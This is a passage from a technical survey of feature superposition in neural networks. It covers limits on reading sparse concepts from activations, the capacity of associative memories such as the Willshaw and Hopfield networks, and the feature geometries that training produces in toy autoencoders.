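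*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives an exact way to find the limit for each concept in a given set of binary concepts, allowing any probe and any threshold. If a linear reading is above the threshold on several inputs, it is also above it on any weighted average of them. Detection therefore fails exactly when some weighted average of inputs with the concept equals some weighted average of inputs without it. A linear programme (a standard type of optimisation problem) finds the smallest number of active concepts at which this happens. The number is 2 for "dog" among the six codewords, because dog and car together give the same activations as piano and tree. It is 3 for red in the three-colour example, because equal amounts of all three colours cancel to zero.

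### Solving an optimisation for each input

A readout can go beyond these limits by working out which concepts are active together on each input, instead of reading each one separately. Compressed sensing does this by finding the list of concept strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activations.

In the colour example, dark red and salmon map to the same point, as do all strengths of the form (1/3 + t, t, t). The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so the method picks dark red. That answer is wrong if the colour is salmon, which uses all three features.

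For yellow, (1, 1, 0), the method would return (0, 0, −1), because its absolute values sum to 1 rather than 2. If the strengths must be non-negative, the method recovers yellow exactly, whereas the matched readout gives red and green a strength of ½ each.

Garg and colleagues restate a 2006 result that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to recover exactly every list of feature strengths with at most k nonzero entries. The number of neurons grows nearly linearly with k instead of nearly quadratically, even though the method must succeed on the same sets of active features.

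The feature directions have to satisfy a condition called restricted isometry. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a version in which combining any 2k features must preserve the squared length of their list of strengths to within about 41%. The condition involves 2k features because the difference between two lists of k strengths can have 2k nonzero entries. If no such difference produces zero activations, different lists always produce different activations. Random directions usually satisfy the condition when n is large enough.

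Faster methods correct the interference step by step. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the feature with the largest reading, re-estimates all the features picked so far, subtracts their contribution from the activations and takes new readings from the remainder. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with random directions, a feature of strength 10 typically changes every other reading by about 0.16, which could hide a feature of strength 0.1 until the stronger feature is subtracted. Iterative hard thresholding instead corrects all the estimates at each step and keeps only the k largest.

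Vompa finds that the best method depends on how unequal the strengths are. Subtracting one feature at a time works better in language models, where strengths fall off steeply from the largest to the smallest. In image models, the strengths are more even and the methods differ less.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders read each feature with one probe, a bias and a function such as ReLU, so Vompa argues that they have the limits of a linear readout. A transformer can in principle carry out a step-by-step method over several layers, so it could store features too densely for an ordinary sparse autoencoder to read. This argument is not evidence that transformers actually do so.

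All these methods require known feature directions, and they assume that a network's activations for several concepts together are the sum of its activations for each. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption in an image-processing network. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were close to the sum of its activations for each.

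### The counting limit

No readout can recover more information than the activations contain. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k active concepts out of m, so identifying the right set takes log₂ C(m, k) bits. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 37, this is 594 bits.

Converting bits into neurons requires an assumption about precision. With unlimited precision, one neuron would be enough. If concept i adds 2ⁱ to its activation, every set of concepts gives a different total, but a million concepts would require a million bits of precision. Shi and colleagues give the general limit for activations between −R and R whose distinguishable values are at least δ apart:

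bits ≤ n × log₂(1 + 2R/δ).

The example needs at least 595 on-off neurons, or at least 75 neurons if each has 256 distinguishable values and so contributes 8 bits.

The bit count is approximately k log₂(m/k) + 1.44k, so when m is much larger than k, it grows like the number of neurons required for compressed sensing. A more elaborate readout can therefore improve on compressed sensing by little more than a constant factor, which depends on the precision. The table compares the readouts for a million concepts with 37 active.

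| Readout | Sets on which it must succeed | Neurons for m = 1,000,000, k = 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Any readout, 256 values per neuron | Every set | At least 75 |
| Compressed sensing | Every set | A constant times 378 are enough |
| Matched readout, threshold ½ | Almost every set | About 4,100 |
| One linear map, error below ½ | Every set | About 303,000 are enough |

### Every set or almost every set

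*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that with m = n² random directions, a threshold of ½ on the matched readings recovers almost every set of k active concepts, for k up to order n/log n. The number of neurons needed then grows roughly in proportion to k. This seems to contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, who prove that the number of neurons must grow almost like k² even with a threshold.

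The results are compatible because they cover different sets of active concepts. Garg and colleagues require success on every set, including those where all the interference has the same sign. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* allows failures on a tiny fraction of random sets. When it does consider every set, its guarantee without noise requires kμ < ½, which again gives roughly quadratic growth in k.

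A simulation in the same paper shows how both can be true of one layer. With 256 neurons and 65,536 random directions, the readout was correct for at least 95% of random pairs of active concepts. But a typical concept in such a layer has about two others whose cosine with it is above ¼. If those two are active together, the absent concept's reading rises above ½. A guarantee for every set could therefore allow only one active concept.

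The papers also seem to disagree about whether a threshold helps, because they treat linear error differently. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examines how small that error can get. It finds that linear readings always contain errors, while thresholded readings can be exactly right. In the simulation, the linear readings had a root-mean-square error of 0.0884, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.0882. A threshold makes an error of this size irrelevant for detection, but it doesn't make the estimated strength any more accurate. Garg and colleagues find that a threshold makes almost no difference to the number of neurons required. However, they allow the linear readout a fixed error ε, and a readout with errors below ½ can already detect every binary concept.

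Vompa combines the fixed tolerance of Garg and colleagues with typical sets of active concepts. Without noise, the matched readout estimates all m strengths to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, if

n ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ).

For a million concepts, k = 37, ε = ½ and δ = 0.01, this is about 5,700 neurons, compared with the 303,000 that guarantee success on every set. Both figures use the same readout and tolerance, so the difference comes entirely from which sets the readout must succeed on.

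Vompa's probability covers both the random choice of directions and the input, but a trained network has one fixed set of directions. The guarantee still holds for most random sets of directions, because only a few sets can fail often if the average failure rate is low. It does not extend to directions chosen by training, or to concepts that tend to be active together because they are related.

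## How many sparse binary patterns can a network store in its connections?

The limits so far apply to concepts that are present together in one activation vector. In an associative memory, only one pattern is active at a time, and the network stores the others in the connections between its neurons. It has to restore a whole pattern when given part of it as a cue. The quantity of interest is now m, the number of stored patterns, and the network has n² connections to store them in instead of n neurons.

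Each pattern is a binary codeword with K of the n neurons on. Patterns are never active together, but they still interfere because they share some connections.

### The Willshaw network

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins published the simplest memory of this kind in 1969. Every pair of neurons has a connection that is either on or off, and every connection is off at first. Storing a pattern switches on the connections between all K of its active neurons, including each neuron's connection to itself. A connection that is already on stays on, however many patterns use it.

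Recall takes one step. The neurons in the cue become active, and every neuron in the network counts its "on" connections to them. A neuron turns on if its count reaches a threshold equal to the number of neurons in the cue. If the cue is part of a stored pattern, all K neurons of that pattern reach the threshold, because storing the pattern switched on every connection among them. Recall therefore never misses a neuron in the pattern, though it may also turn on neurons outside it.

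Suppose the four-neuron layer has stored dog (1100), piano (1010) and lamp (0110). The complete pattern for dog activates neurons 1 and 2. Storing piano connected neuron 3 to neuron 1, and storing lamp connected it to neuron 2, so neuron 3 turns on as well. The network recalls 1110, which is not a stored pattern.

### Filling half the connections

A random pattern uses two given neurons with probability of about K²/n². As Sacramento and Wichert (2012) show in *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory*, the fraction of connections that are on after m random patterns is therefore

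p = 1 − (1 − K²/n²)ᵐ ≈ 1 − exp(−mK²/n²).

This is the formula for a union of codewords, with pairs of neurons in place of single neurons. Solving it for m gives

m ≈ −ln(1 − p) × n²/K²,

so half the connections are on after about ln 2 × n²/K² patterns. For n = 1,000 and K = 10, that is 0.693 × 10,000, or about 6,900 patterns.

A neuron outside the pattern turns on by mistake only if all its connections to the cue are on. If the cue is a complete pattern and the connections are independent, the probability of this is pᴷ. With p = ½ and K = 10, the probability is 1 in 1,024, and 990 neurons are outside the pattern, so each recall turns on about one neuron by mistake. Independence is an approximation that works for sparse patterns in large networks.

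With an average of one false neuron per recall, most recalls are still imperfect. For 99% of them to be perfect, the network can store only about 3,800 patterns, by the same calculation. A partial cue also causes more errors. If 6,900 patterns are stored and the cue is five of a pattern's ten neurons, a neuron needs only five "on" connections from the cue to be falsely activated, and about 31 neurons have them. To reduce the average to one false neuron again, the network can store no more than about 2,900 patterns.

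### Why K should grow like log n

If K is too small, a few stray connections can turn on a false neuron. If K is too large, each pattern switches on so many connections that the matrix fills quickly. The table shows this for 1,000 neurons. In each row, the network stores patterns until recall from a complete pattern produces one false neuron on average. Each pattern contains log₂ C(n, K) bits.

| K | Connections on | Patterns | Bits per pattern | Bits per connection |
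|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 8,000 | 19 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 18% | 12,300 | 35 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 42% | 8,600 | 64 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 50% | 7,000 | 78 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 71% | 3,100 | 138 | 0.43 |

The network stores the most patterns at K = 4 but the most information at K = 8. The value of 8 agrees with the optimum of log₂ n − 2 that Sacouto and Wichert (2023) give in *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*.

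In very large networks, a pattern has about K log₂ n bits. Allowing one false neuron means that npᴷ = 1, so K = log₂ n / log₂(1/p). Multiplying the bits per pattern by the number of patterns and dividing by n² gives

bits per connection ≈ ln(p) × ln(1 − p) / ln 2.

This is largest at p = ½, where K = log₂ n, and it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. The 1,000-neuron network falls short of 0.69 mainly because each of its patterns, with K = 10, has 78 bits instead of K log₂ n ≈ 100.

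The figure of ln 2 is easiest to interpret when the cue and the recalled pattern are different, as in a memory that links names to faces. When the network completes its own patterns, the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 always equals the one from 2 to 1, so the n² connections hold at most n²/2 bits. The patterns of a large network contain ln 2 × n² bits, or about 0.69n², so the rest must come from the cue.

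Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2017), in their survey *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories*, therefore distinguish the information in the stored patterns from the information that recall adds to the cue. For the Willshaw network, recall adds at most (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17 bits per connection. This value comes from using a cue that contains half of a pattern's active neurons. With such a cue, the number of active neurons per pattern, K, must double to keep false neurons equally rare, which halves the bits per connection. Recall then adds only the missing half of each pattern, which halves the value again.

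### Dense patterns in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores dense patterns, in which each neuron is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Storing a pattern raises the connection weight between two neurons by 1 if they have the same sign and lowers it by 1 if they differ. During recall, each neuron takes the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.

When the cue is a stored pattern, that pattern contributes a signal of about n to each neuron's input. The other m − 1 patterns contribute about mn random terms of +1 or −1, whose sum has a standard deviation of about √(mn). The probability of an error at a given neuron is roughly exp(−n/(2m)), so the whole pattern is stable if m is below n/(2 ln n).

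According to Gritsenko and colleagues, this is the limit for recalling a typical pattern exactly, and the limit for recalling every stored pattern exactly is half as large. If a recalled pattern can have a few neurons wrong, the network can store about 0.14n patterns. For 1,000 neurons, the three limits are about 72, 36 and 140.

The Willshaw network with K = 10 stores about 50 times as many patterns as the Hopfield network's 140. But each sparse pattern contains 78 bits of information, compared with 1,000 for each of the Hopfield network's dense patterns, so the Willshaw network stores only about four times as much information in total (540,000 bits versus 140,000). It also needs only one bit per connection, whereas the Hopfield network must store a number for each.

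A Willshaw network can store only a few dense patterns. With K = 500, each pattern uses a quarter of the connections, and 99% of the connections are on after 16 patterns.

### What is proven about sparse memories

Amari's network combines the two designs. Its patterns are sparse, and the weight of each connection is the number of stored patterns in which both of its neurons are active. The Gripon–Berrou network has on-off connections like Willshaw's and divides the neurons into K blocks, with exactly one active neuron per block in every pattern.

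Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2016) compare all three in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, using random patterns with about ln n active neurons. They apply three criteria:

- A given stored pattern is stable, meaning that one step of recall reproduces it exactly.
- One step restores a stored pattern after a fraction ρ of its active neurons has gone missing.
- The network does not recognise a random pattern that it never stored.

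All three networks meet the first two criteria with on the order of n²/(ln n)² patterns. For the Willshaw network, the paper also proves that a given pattern is almost always stable if m is below 0.46 n²/(ln n)² and almost never stable if m is above it. By the earlier argument with K = ln n, the expected number of false neurons is about n^(1 + ln p), where p is the fraction of connections that are on. This number goes to zero only if p is below 1/e, or about 37%, which gives the constant −ln(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.46. If half of the pattern is missing, the constant falls to 0.15.

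The results for the other two networks are less complete. Amari's network is stable below 0.135 n²/(ln n)² patterns and fails above 0.46 n²/(ln n)², with no result in between. For the Gripon–Berrou network, the paper proves that recall works up to a limit but not that it fails above that limit, because the proof of failure assumes that neurons are active independently, which the blocks prevent.

The third criterion allows more patterns than recall does. A Willshaw network wrongly recognises a random pattern only if all of the roughly K²/2 connections between the pattern's active units are on. In large networks this becomes likely at about (2n²/K²) ln K patterns, well after recall has failed.

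In simulations with 2,048 neurons and K = 8, the networks had to restore patterns from four of their eight active neurons. For a given number of patterns, Gripon–Berrou made the fewest errors, followed by Willshaw and then Amari. Gripon–Berrou's blocks allow fewer possible patterns, so each pattern carries 64 bits instead of 73, but they also remove the connections within blocks. These two effects nearly cancel, so the stored information per connection differs by less than 1% between Gripon–Berrou and Willshaw for the same number of patterns.

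Gripon and colleagues conclude that storing counts in the connections offers no gain over using on-off connections. Gritsenko and colleagues suspect that Amari's network did worse because of its learning rule and threshold. A rule that first subtracts each neuron's average activity reaches about 0.72 bits per connection in the limit of very large networks and very sparse patterns, slightly above the 0.69 of Willshaw's network.

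Repeating the recall step can correct more errors, but the network may never settle on an answer. This can happen in a Willshaw network if only the neurons with the highest total turn on at each step. For example, if neurons 1 and 5 in a five-neuron network each have connections to 2, 3 and 4, a cue of neuron 1 activates neurons 1 to 4. In the next step, only neuron 1 turns on because it has the highest total, and the cycle repeats. With a fixed threshold, the network always settles, but it made more errors in the simulations.

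All these capacities hold for random patterns that use every neuron about equally often. Real data would overfill some connections and leave others unused. Sacouto and Wichert show that the pixels of ordinary image collections are neither sparse nor evenly used, so they train an encoder to produce patterns that are both. Each of its K groups of neurons covers one region of the image, and the neuron that best matches the region turns on. A penalty on neurons that turn on too often evens out their use. The resulting patterns worked almost as well as random ones in a Willshaw memory.

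### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

In the sparse distributed memory that Pentti Kanerva introduced in 1988, "sparse" describes the storage locations rather than the patterns. The patterns are dense binary words of, say, 1,000 bits, about half of them ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible words, far too many to give each its own location, so the memory has a limited number of locations, whose fixed random addresses are sparse in the space of all words.

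To store a word, the memory selects every location whose address differs from the word in at most a set number of bits. Each location has one counter per bit. In the selected locations, the memory adds 1 to a counter if the word has a 1 at that bit and subtracts 1 if it has a 0. To read a word, the memory selects locations in the same way, adds up their counters for each bit and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive. If the word is damaged, the memory still selects many of the original locations, so it can often correct the word.

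The selected locations form a sparse code. With a million locations and a limit of 451 differing bits, a word selects about 1,100 locations. Two unrelated words share about one location on average, because the expected overlap is K²/n, with K = 1,100 and n = 1,000,000. Dense patterns can therefore interfere very little once the memory has turned them into sparse sets of locations, but this requires a million locations with 1,000 counters each.

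### Connections among three or more neurons

A connection can also join more than two neurons. In a Willshaw network of order r, each connection joins r neurons and is on if all of them are active in at least one stored pattern. A random pattern with K of the n neurons active includes all r neurons in a given connection with probability about (K/n)ʳ, so half the connections are on after about ln 2 × (n/K)ʳ patterns.

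Löwe and Vermet (2026) prove in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities* that Willshaw and Amari networks can store a number of patterns of this order, up to a positive constant that they do not calculate. They assume independent random patterns in which each neuron is active with probability (ln n)/n, so K is about ln n and the capacity grows like nʳ/(ln n)ʳ.

The theorem covers only the stability of one given pattern, not of all stored patterns at once. The paper leaves the repair of damaged patterns to future work. Since an associative memory is meant to complete partial patterns, the result is an encouraging first step but does not yet establish a usable capacity.

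For the Gripon–Berrou network, the paper finds a much smaller capacity, of order cʳ, where c is the number of neurons in a block. Löwe and Vermet attribute the difference to the requirement of one active neuron per block, which leaves fewer possible patterns. The number and size of the blocks seem at least as important, because the same requirement did not change the order of growth in the 2016 comparison, which used a small number of large blocks. The new paper uses many small blocks. With 1,000 blocks of 7 neurons, one neuron in seven is active, and for r = 3 the guarantee covers fewer than 7³ = 343 patterns. Since c equals n/K, the capacity still follows (n/K)ʳ, but n/K is now small.

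Higher orders need many more connections. For n = 1,000 and K = 10, order-3 connections that are half full correspond to about 693,000 patterns, 100 times as many as with pairs. But 1,000 neurons form 166 million triples, 333 times the 499,500 pairs. This comparison somewhat understates the capacity of triples, because a false neuron now needs 45 "on" connections instead of 10, so well over half of the connections can be on. For dense Hopfield networks, Gritsenko and colleagues report that storage per connection falls as the order increases.

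Löwe and Vermet also let the order grow with the network, as r = κ ln n for a constant κ between 0 and 1. The number of patterns is then about αʳ⁻¹ × (n/ln n)ʳ, where α is a small constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but the number of connections grows even faster, roughly like (en/(κ ln n))ʳ. Each pattern contains only on the order of (ln n)² bits of information, so the stored information per connection falls towards zero at the loads the theorem guarantees.

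### More patterns, less information

A network can hold many more patterns if it only has to tell whether it has seen a pattern before. Sacramento and Wichert use a Willshaw network in this way. It reports a pattern as familiar if all the connections among its K neurons are on, so it never fails to recognise a stored pattern. To keep the rate of false recognition at ε, it can store

m ≈ −(n²/K²) × ln(1 − ε^(2/K²))

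patterns. For n = 1,000, K = 10 and ε = 1%, this is about 24,300, or 3.5 times the number at which recall starts to produce one false neuron. But the answer is only "familiar" or "new", which provides at most one bit per stored pattern. The total is at most 24,300 bits, less than a twentieth of the 540,000 bits in the 6,900 patterns of the recall network.

A similar trade-off arises when a network has to keep storing new patterns. The Willshaw rule never switches a connection off, so the matrix eventually fills and recall fails for old and new patterns alike. A network that also switches connections off can keep storing new patterns, but it gradually erases the old ones. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) summarise the limits for on-off connections. If the connections change easily, the number of patterns that survive grows only with the logarithm of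 the number of connections. If they change rarely, it grows with the square root, but each pattern then alters few connections and stores little information. Benna and Fusi make the number grow almost in proportion to the number of connections by giving each connection several internal variables, some of which change quickly and others slowly, so each connection has to hold more than one bit.

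## Which feature arrangements does training produce?

The codes and memories discussed so far used codewords that someone designed or drew at random. In a trained network, gradient descent sets the directions by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce an error measure called the loss. Elhage and colleagues began the study of these directions with an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it) small enough to inspect completely.

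### The toy autoencoder

The input is a list of m feature strengths. Each strength is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into n dimensions and reads every feature with a matched readout, a bias and ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training looks for the feature directions W and biases b with the smallest average value of

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

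where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts. Because the researchers generate the features themselves, they know exactly what the network should represent.

When a network represents five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions, their arrangement depends on the probability p that each feature is active. If all five are always active, the two most important ones get perpendicular directions and the network drops the other three. At p = 0.2, the four most important features share the two dimensions as two pairs of opposite directions. At p = 0.1, the network represents all five features, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions change in the same way as p falls. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones last.

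None of this happens without the ReLU. For a linear network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

The first sum falls as directions approach length 1, and the second grows with every overlap, whatever its sign. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU and rare features, most inputs contain at most one active feature. If that feature has strength 1, the second sum becomes

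Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

A negative overlap now costs nothing as long as the bias is not positive, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps.

### A dimension of its own, a shared one, or none

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. The network can represent one feature and always output the average value for the other, or it can represent both in opposite directions.

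If it keeps the first feature, the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4), the importance of the second feature times its variance. Opposite directions without a bias cause errors only when both features are active, and the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. For I up to 1, sharing therefore wins when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share if each is active on less than 57% of inputs. If one is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to 16%, and above it the network does better to drop the less important feature.

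At the limit, the two arrangements have equal losses but very different weights, so the best arrangement jumps from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in both their calculations and trained networks, and compare the jumps to phase changes in physics.

Their list of candidates was incomplete. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment on the paper, worked out the exact loss for a version without biases and found another arrangement. When both features are important and often active, their directions can point the same way, and the network then outputs the average of the two for each feature. With two equally important features that are always active, this gives an expected loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for either of the other arrangements.

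### Pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons

To study geometry alone, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and equally rare, and trained networks with 400 features in 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, but the number leveled off for long stretches at one feature per dimension and again at two.

At the level of two features per dimension, the features form opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to the others. This arrangement is probably so stable because it has the most features possible without positive overlaps, so a ReLU can remove all the interference from a single active feature. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can avoid positive overlaps with each other, so any further feature would introduce them.

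A feature's dimensionality is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. Across features, this fraction clusters at a few values, each corresponding to a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Cosines within the shape | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
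| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | both signs | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. Larger sets break up into small shapes at right angles. For example, five electrons in three dimensions form a triangle with one point above it and one below. A network with this arrangement has three features with dimensionality 2/3 and two with 1/2, instead of five with 3/5, because the triangle and the pair do not interfere with each other.

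Unequal features distort the shapes. When five features form a pentagon and each is active on 5% of inputs, making one more common moves the others away from it, and making it rarer moves them closer. Once one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution drops it and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent has trouble making this switch, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. A shape from a single training run may therefore be one where training got stuck before reaching the best solution. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that the neatness of the shapes is at least partly specific to their toy model.

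### The fourth-moment condition

Scherlis and colleagues found an exact condition for sharing in a different toy model. Its task is to compute

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₘxₘ²

with n neurons, fewer than m, that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i.

A neuron that serves two features computes (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². The middle term is not part of the answer, but it is zero whenever either feature is absent, so it does little harm if both are rare. The expected loss is

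(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

Here κ is the fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. Since the variance is fixed at 1, κ is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally strong. κ is 3 for a normal distribution and 1/p for a feature that is ±1/√p on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest.

The network has n dimensions' worth of capacity to divide among its features, where capacity is another name for dimensionality. If the length of each direction is the best one for its capacity C, a little more capacity reduces the loss at the rate

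2 × ((κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)C + 2))².

When κ is above 3, this rate falls as C grows, so the first share of a dimension helps more than the last, and the best allocation can give features fractions of a dimension. When κ is below 3, each additional share helps more than the one before, so the best allocation gives the n most important features a full dimension each and drops the others. In the two-valued example, sharing dimensions can be best only if p is below 1/3.

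When κ is above 3, a feature's importance v determines how much capacity it gets. The total capacity available sets a threshold λ. Features with v above λ get a whole dimension, those with v below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. With p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 22% and 100% of λ. With p = 0.01, the range starts at 2%.

The number 3 is specific to this model. In the ReLU autoencoder, two equally important features could usefully share a dimension up to p = 0.57. The quadratic network also puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group, instead of the small polygons seen in the autoencoder. Its loss squares every overlap, so an overlap of −0.5 is as harmful as one of 0.5 and opposite pairs have no special advantage.

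### What the spectral account adds

Ivanov and colleagues (2026) explain the shapes with the frame operator WWᵀ, which gives the total squared length of the features along each direction. They trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features, in 16 to 512 dimensions and at 50 levels of sparsity. In nearly every autoencoder, the features' dimensionalities added up to approximately n, the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible.

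They prove that if the features' dimensionalities add up to exactly n, the features must fall into groups that are perpendicular to each other, and each group must be a tight frame, with its squared length spread evenly over its own subspace. The proof compares each feature's dimensionality with its leverage, which determined how well the pseudoinverse could read it. Dimensionality can never exceed leverage, and the leverages add up to n, so if the dimensionalities also add up to n, the two must be equal for every feature. They are equal only when the feature lies entirely within a subspace where the frame operator stretches all directions by the same factor.

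Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. If each feature's direction has length 1, the frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the line. Each feature's dimensionality is 1 divided by its eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for the features in the triangle and 1/2 for the opposite pair. The eigenvalues distinguish the two groups even if the features are listed in random order and the axes are rotated.

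Scherlis and colleagues showed in 2022 that when a network uses its full capacity, its features form perpendicular groups. The newer paper adds evidence that trained autoencoders come close to using their full capacity. It also provides a measure of how far each feature spreads over several groups when they fall short. The shortfall is largest for very rare features, some of which spread widely.

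The frame operator does not explain all of the geometry. If a plane contains two perpendicular directions and a second perpendicular pair rotated from the first by any angle, the four directions form a tight frame, and each has a dimensionality of 1/2. They form two opposite pairs only if the rotation is a quarter or half turn and the signs are suitable. Training produces opposite pairs because the ReLU removes negative overlaps. The frame operator cannot capture this preference because it stays the same when a direction's sign is flipped. Full use of capacity has been tested only in toy models.

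### Neurons that share without needing to

All these arrangements result from a shortage of dimensions, but Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Because the initial weights are random, two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. A penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise in the activations, can keep both features on that neuron.

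Such coincidences are common. If 50 features were each assigned at random to one of 50 neurons, about 13 neurons would represent two or more features and about 18 would represent none. Training may separate some of the features that share a neuron, but Lecomte and colleagues found that this sharing persisted both in their simplified theory and in networks they trained.

### When features occur together

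In the models so far, features are active independently of each other, unlike real features. Elhage and colleagues tested whether features that always appear together still tend to have orthogonal directions in a larger network. They trained a network with two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, and the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. An input that contains only one of the sets therefore causes almost no interference, even though the layer represents twice as many features as it has dimensions.

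When there isn't enough room for perpendicular directions, features that occur together get neighboring directions or merge into one. For example, a network might represent two binary features in one dimension, where each is present on a fraction p of inputs and, when one is present, the other is present with probability q. With opposite directions and a ReLU, the network outputs zero for both features when they appear together, so the expected squared error is 2pq. With identical directions, it outputs the average of the two features for each. This is exact when both are present and off by ½ for each when only one is, so the expected squared error is p(1 − q). Identical directions therefore give a lower error when q is above 1/3.

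The merged pair has a lower error, but the network's output no longer shows which of the two features is present. When only one is active, the output contains half of each. Elhage and colleagues observed such merging with three pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were active on less than 5% of inputs, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, and all three had merged by the time the features were active on about 25% of inputs.

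### Overlap that helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap between correlated features is often useful. Suppose two features always have the same strength x, and both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension. The matched reading of the first feature then gets x/2 from itself and x/2 from the second. These add up to x, so the reading is exact even though half of it is interference.

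More generally, suppose that the features are so strongly correlated that all inputs lie in an n-dimensional subspace. The best linear network projects onto this subspace, and the interference on feature i is then

(1 − |wᵢ|²) xᵢ.

The interference is proportional to the feature's own strength, so it exactly makes up the part of the reading that is missing because the direction is short. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared lengths average 0.1, and a typical feature gets 90% of its reading from other features. The squared lengths add up to n (here 1,000), whereas a network that treats interference as noise needs directions of length about 1, whose squared lengths total about m (here 10,000). Weight decay, a common loss term that penalises large weights, therefore favours the projection.

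Prieto and colleagues tested this on text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network is the same ReLU autoencoder as before.

With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear readout explained 98% of the variation in the months, although no two of them were orthogonal. Because "Christmas" lay near "December", the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared, their contributions nearly cancelled.

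The word "Beatles" shows how helpful and harmful interference combine. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly detected it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variation in the word, because the band members' surnames and other related words contributed to the network's reading of it. This context made the reading more accurate in 81% of the passages with "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias prevented most false readings.

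However, clusters are weak evidence that a network represents their members well. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variation lay in the right cluster. The network had learned what kind of passage such a word appears in, but often could not determine whether the word itself was present.

### Do different training runs agree?

If the data determines the arrangement, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks trained to name the class with the most evidence in the input. They trained ten networks for each condition, calculated the cosine between every two classes in each network, and correlated these lists of cosines across all 45 pairs of networks.

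| Inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Correlated in a cycle, like the months | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The value can be low even when two networks learn the same shape. Independent features are interchangeable, so the networks could form the same polygon with the classes in a different order, and the comparison would count this as a difference. Correlation between features provides a reason for particular classes to be neighbours.

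### A cost or a record of the data?

Agreement between training runs doesn't show whether overlap between features is a harm that training minimises or a reflection of structure in the data, because either could produce it. Stevinson and colleagues expected agreement for the first reason, arguing that networks keep features apart if they are often active together. The circle of months would lead to the same agreement for the second reason.

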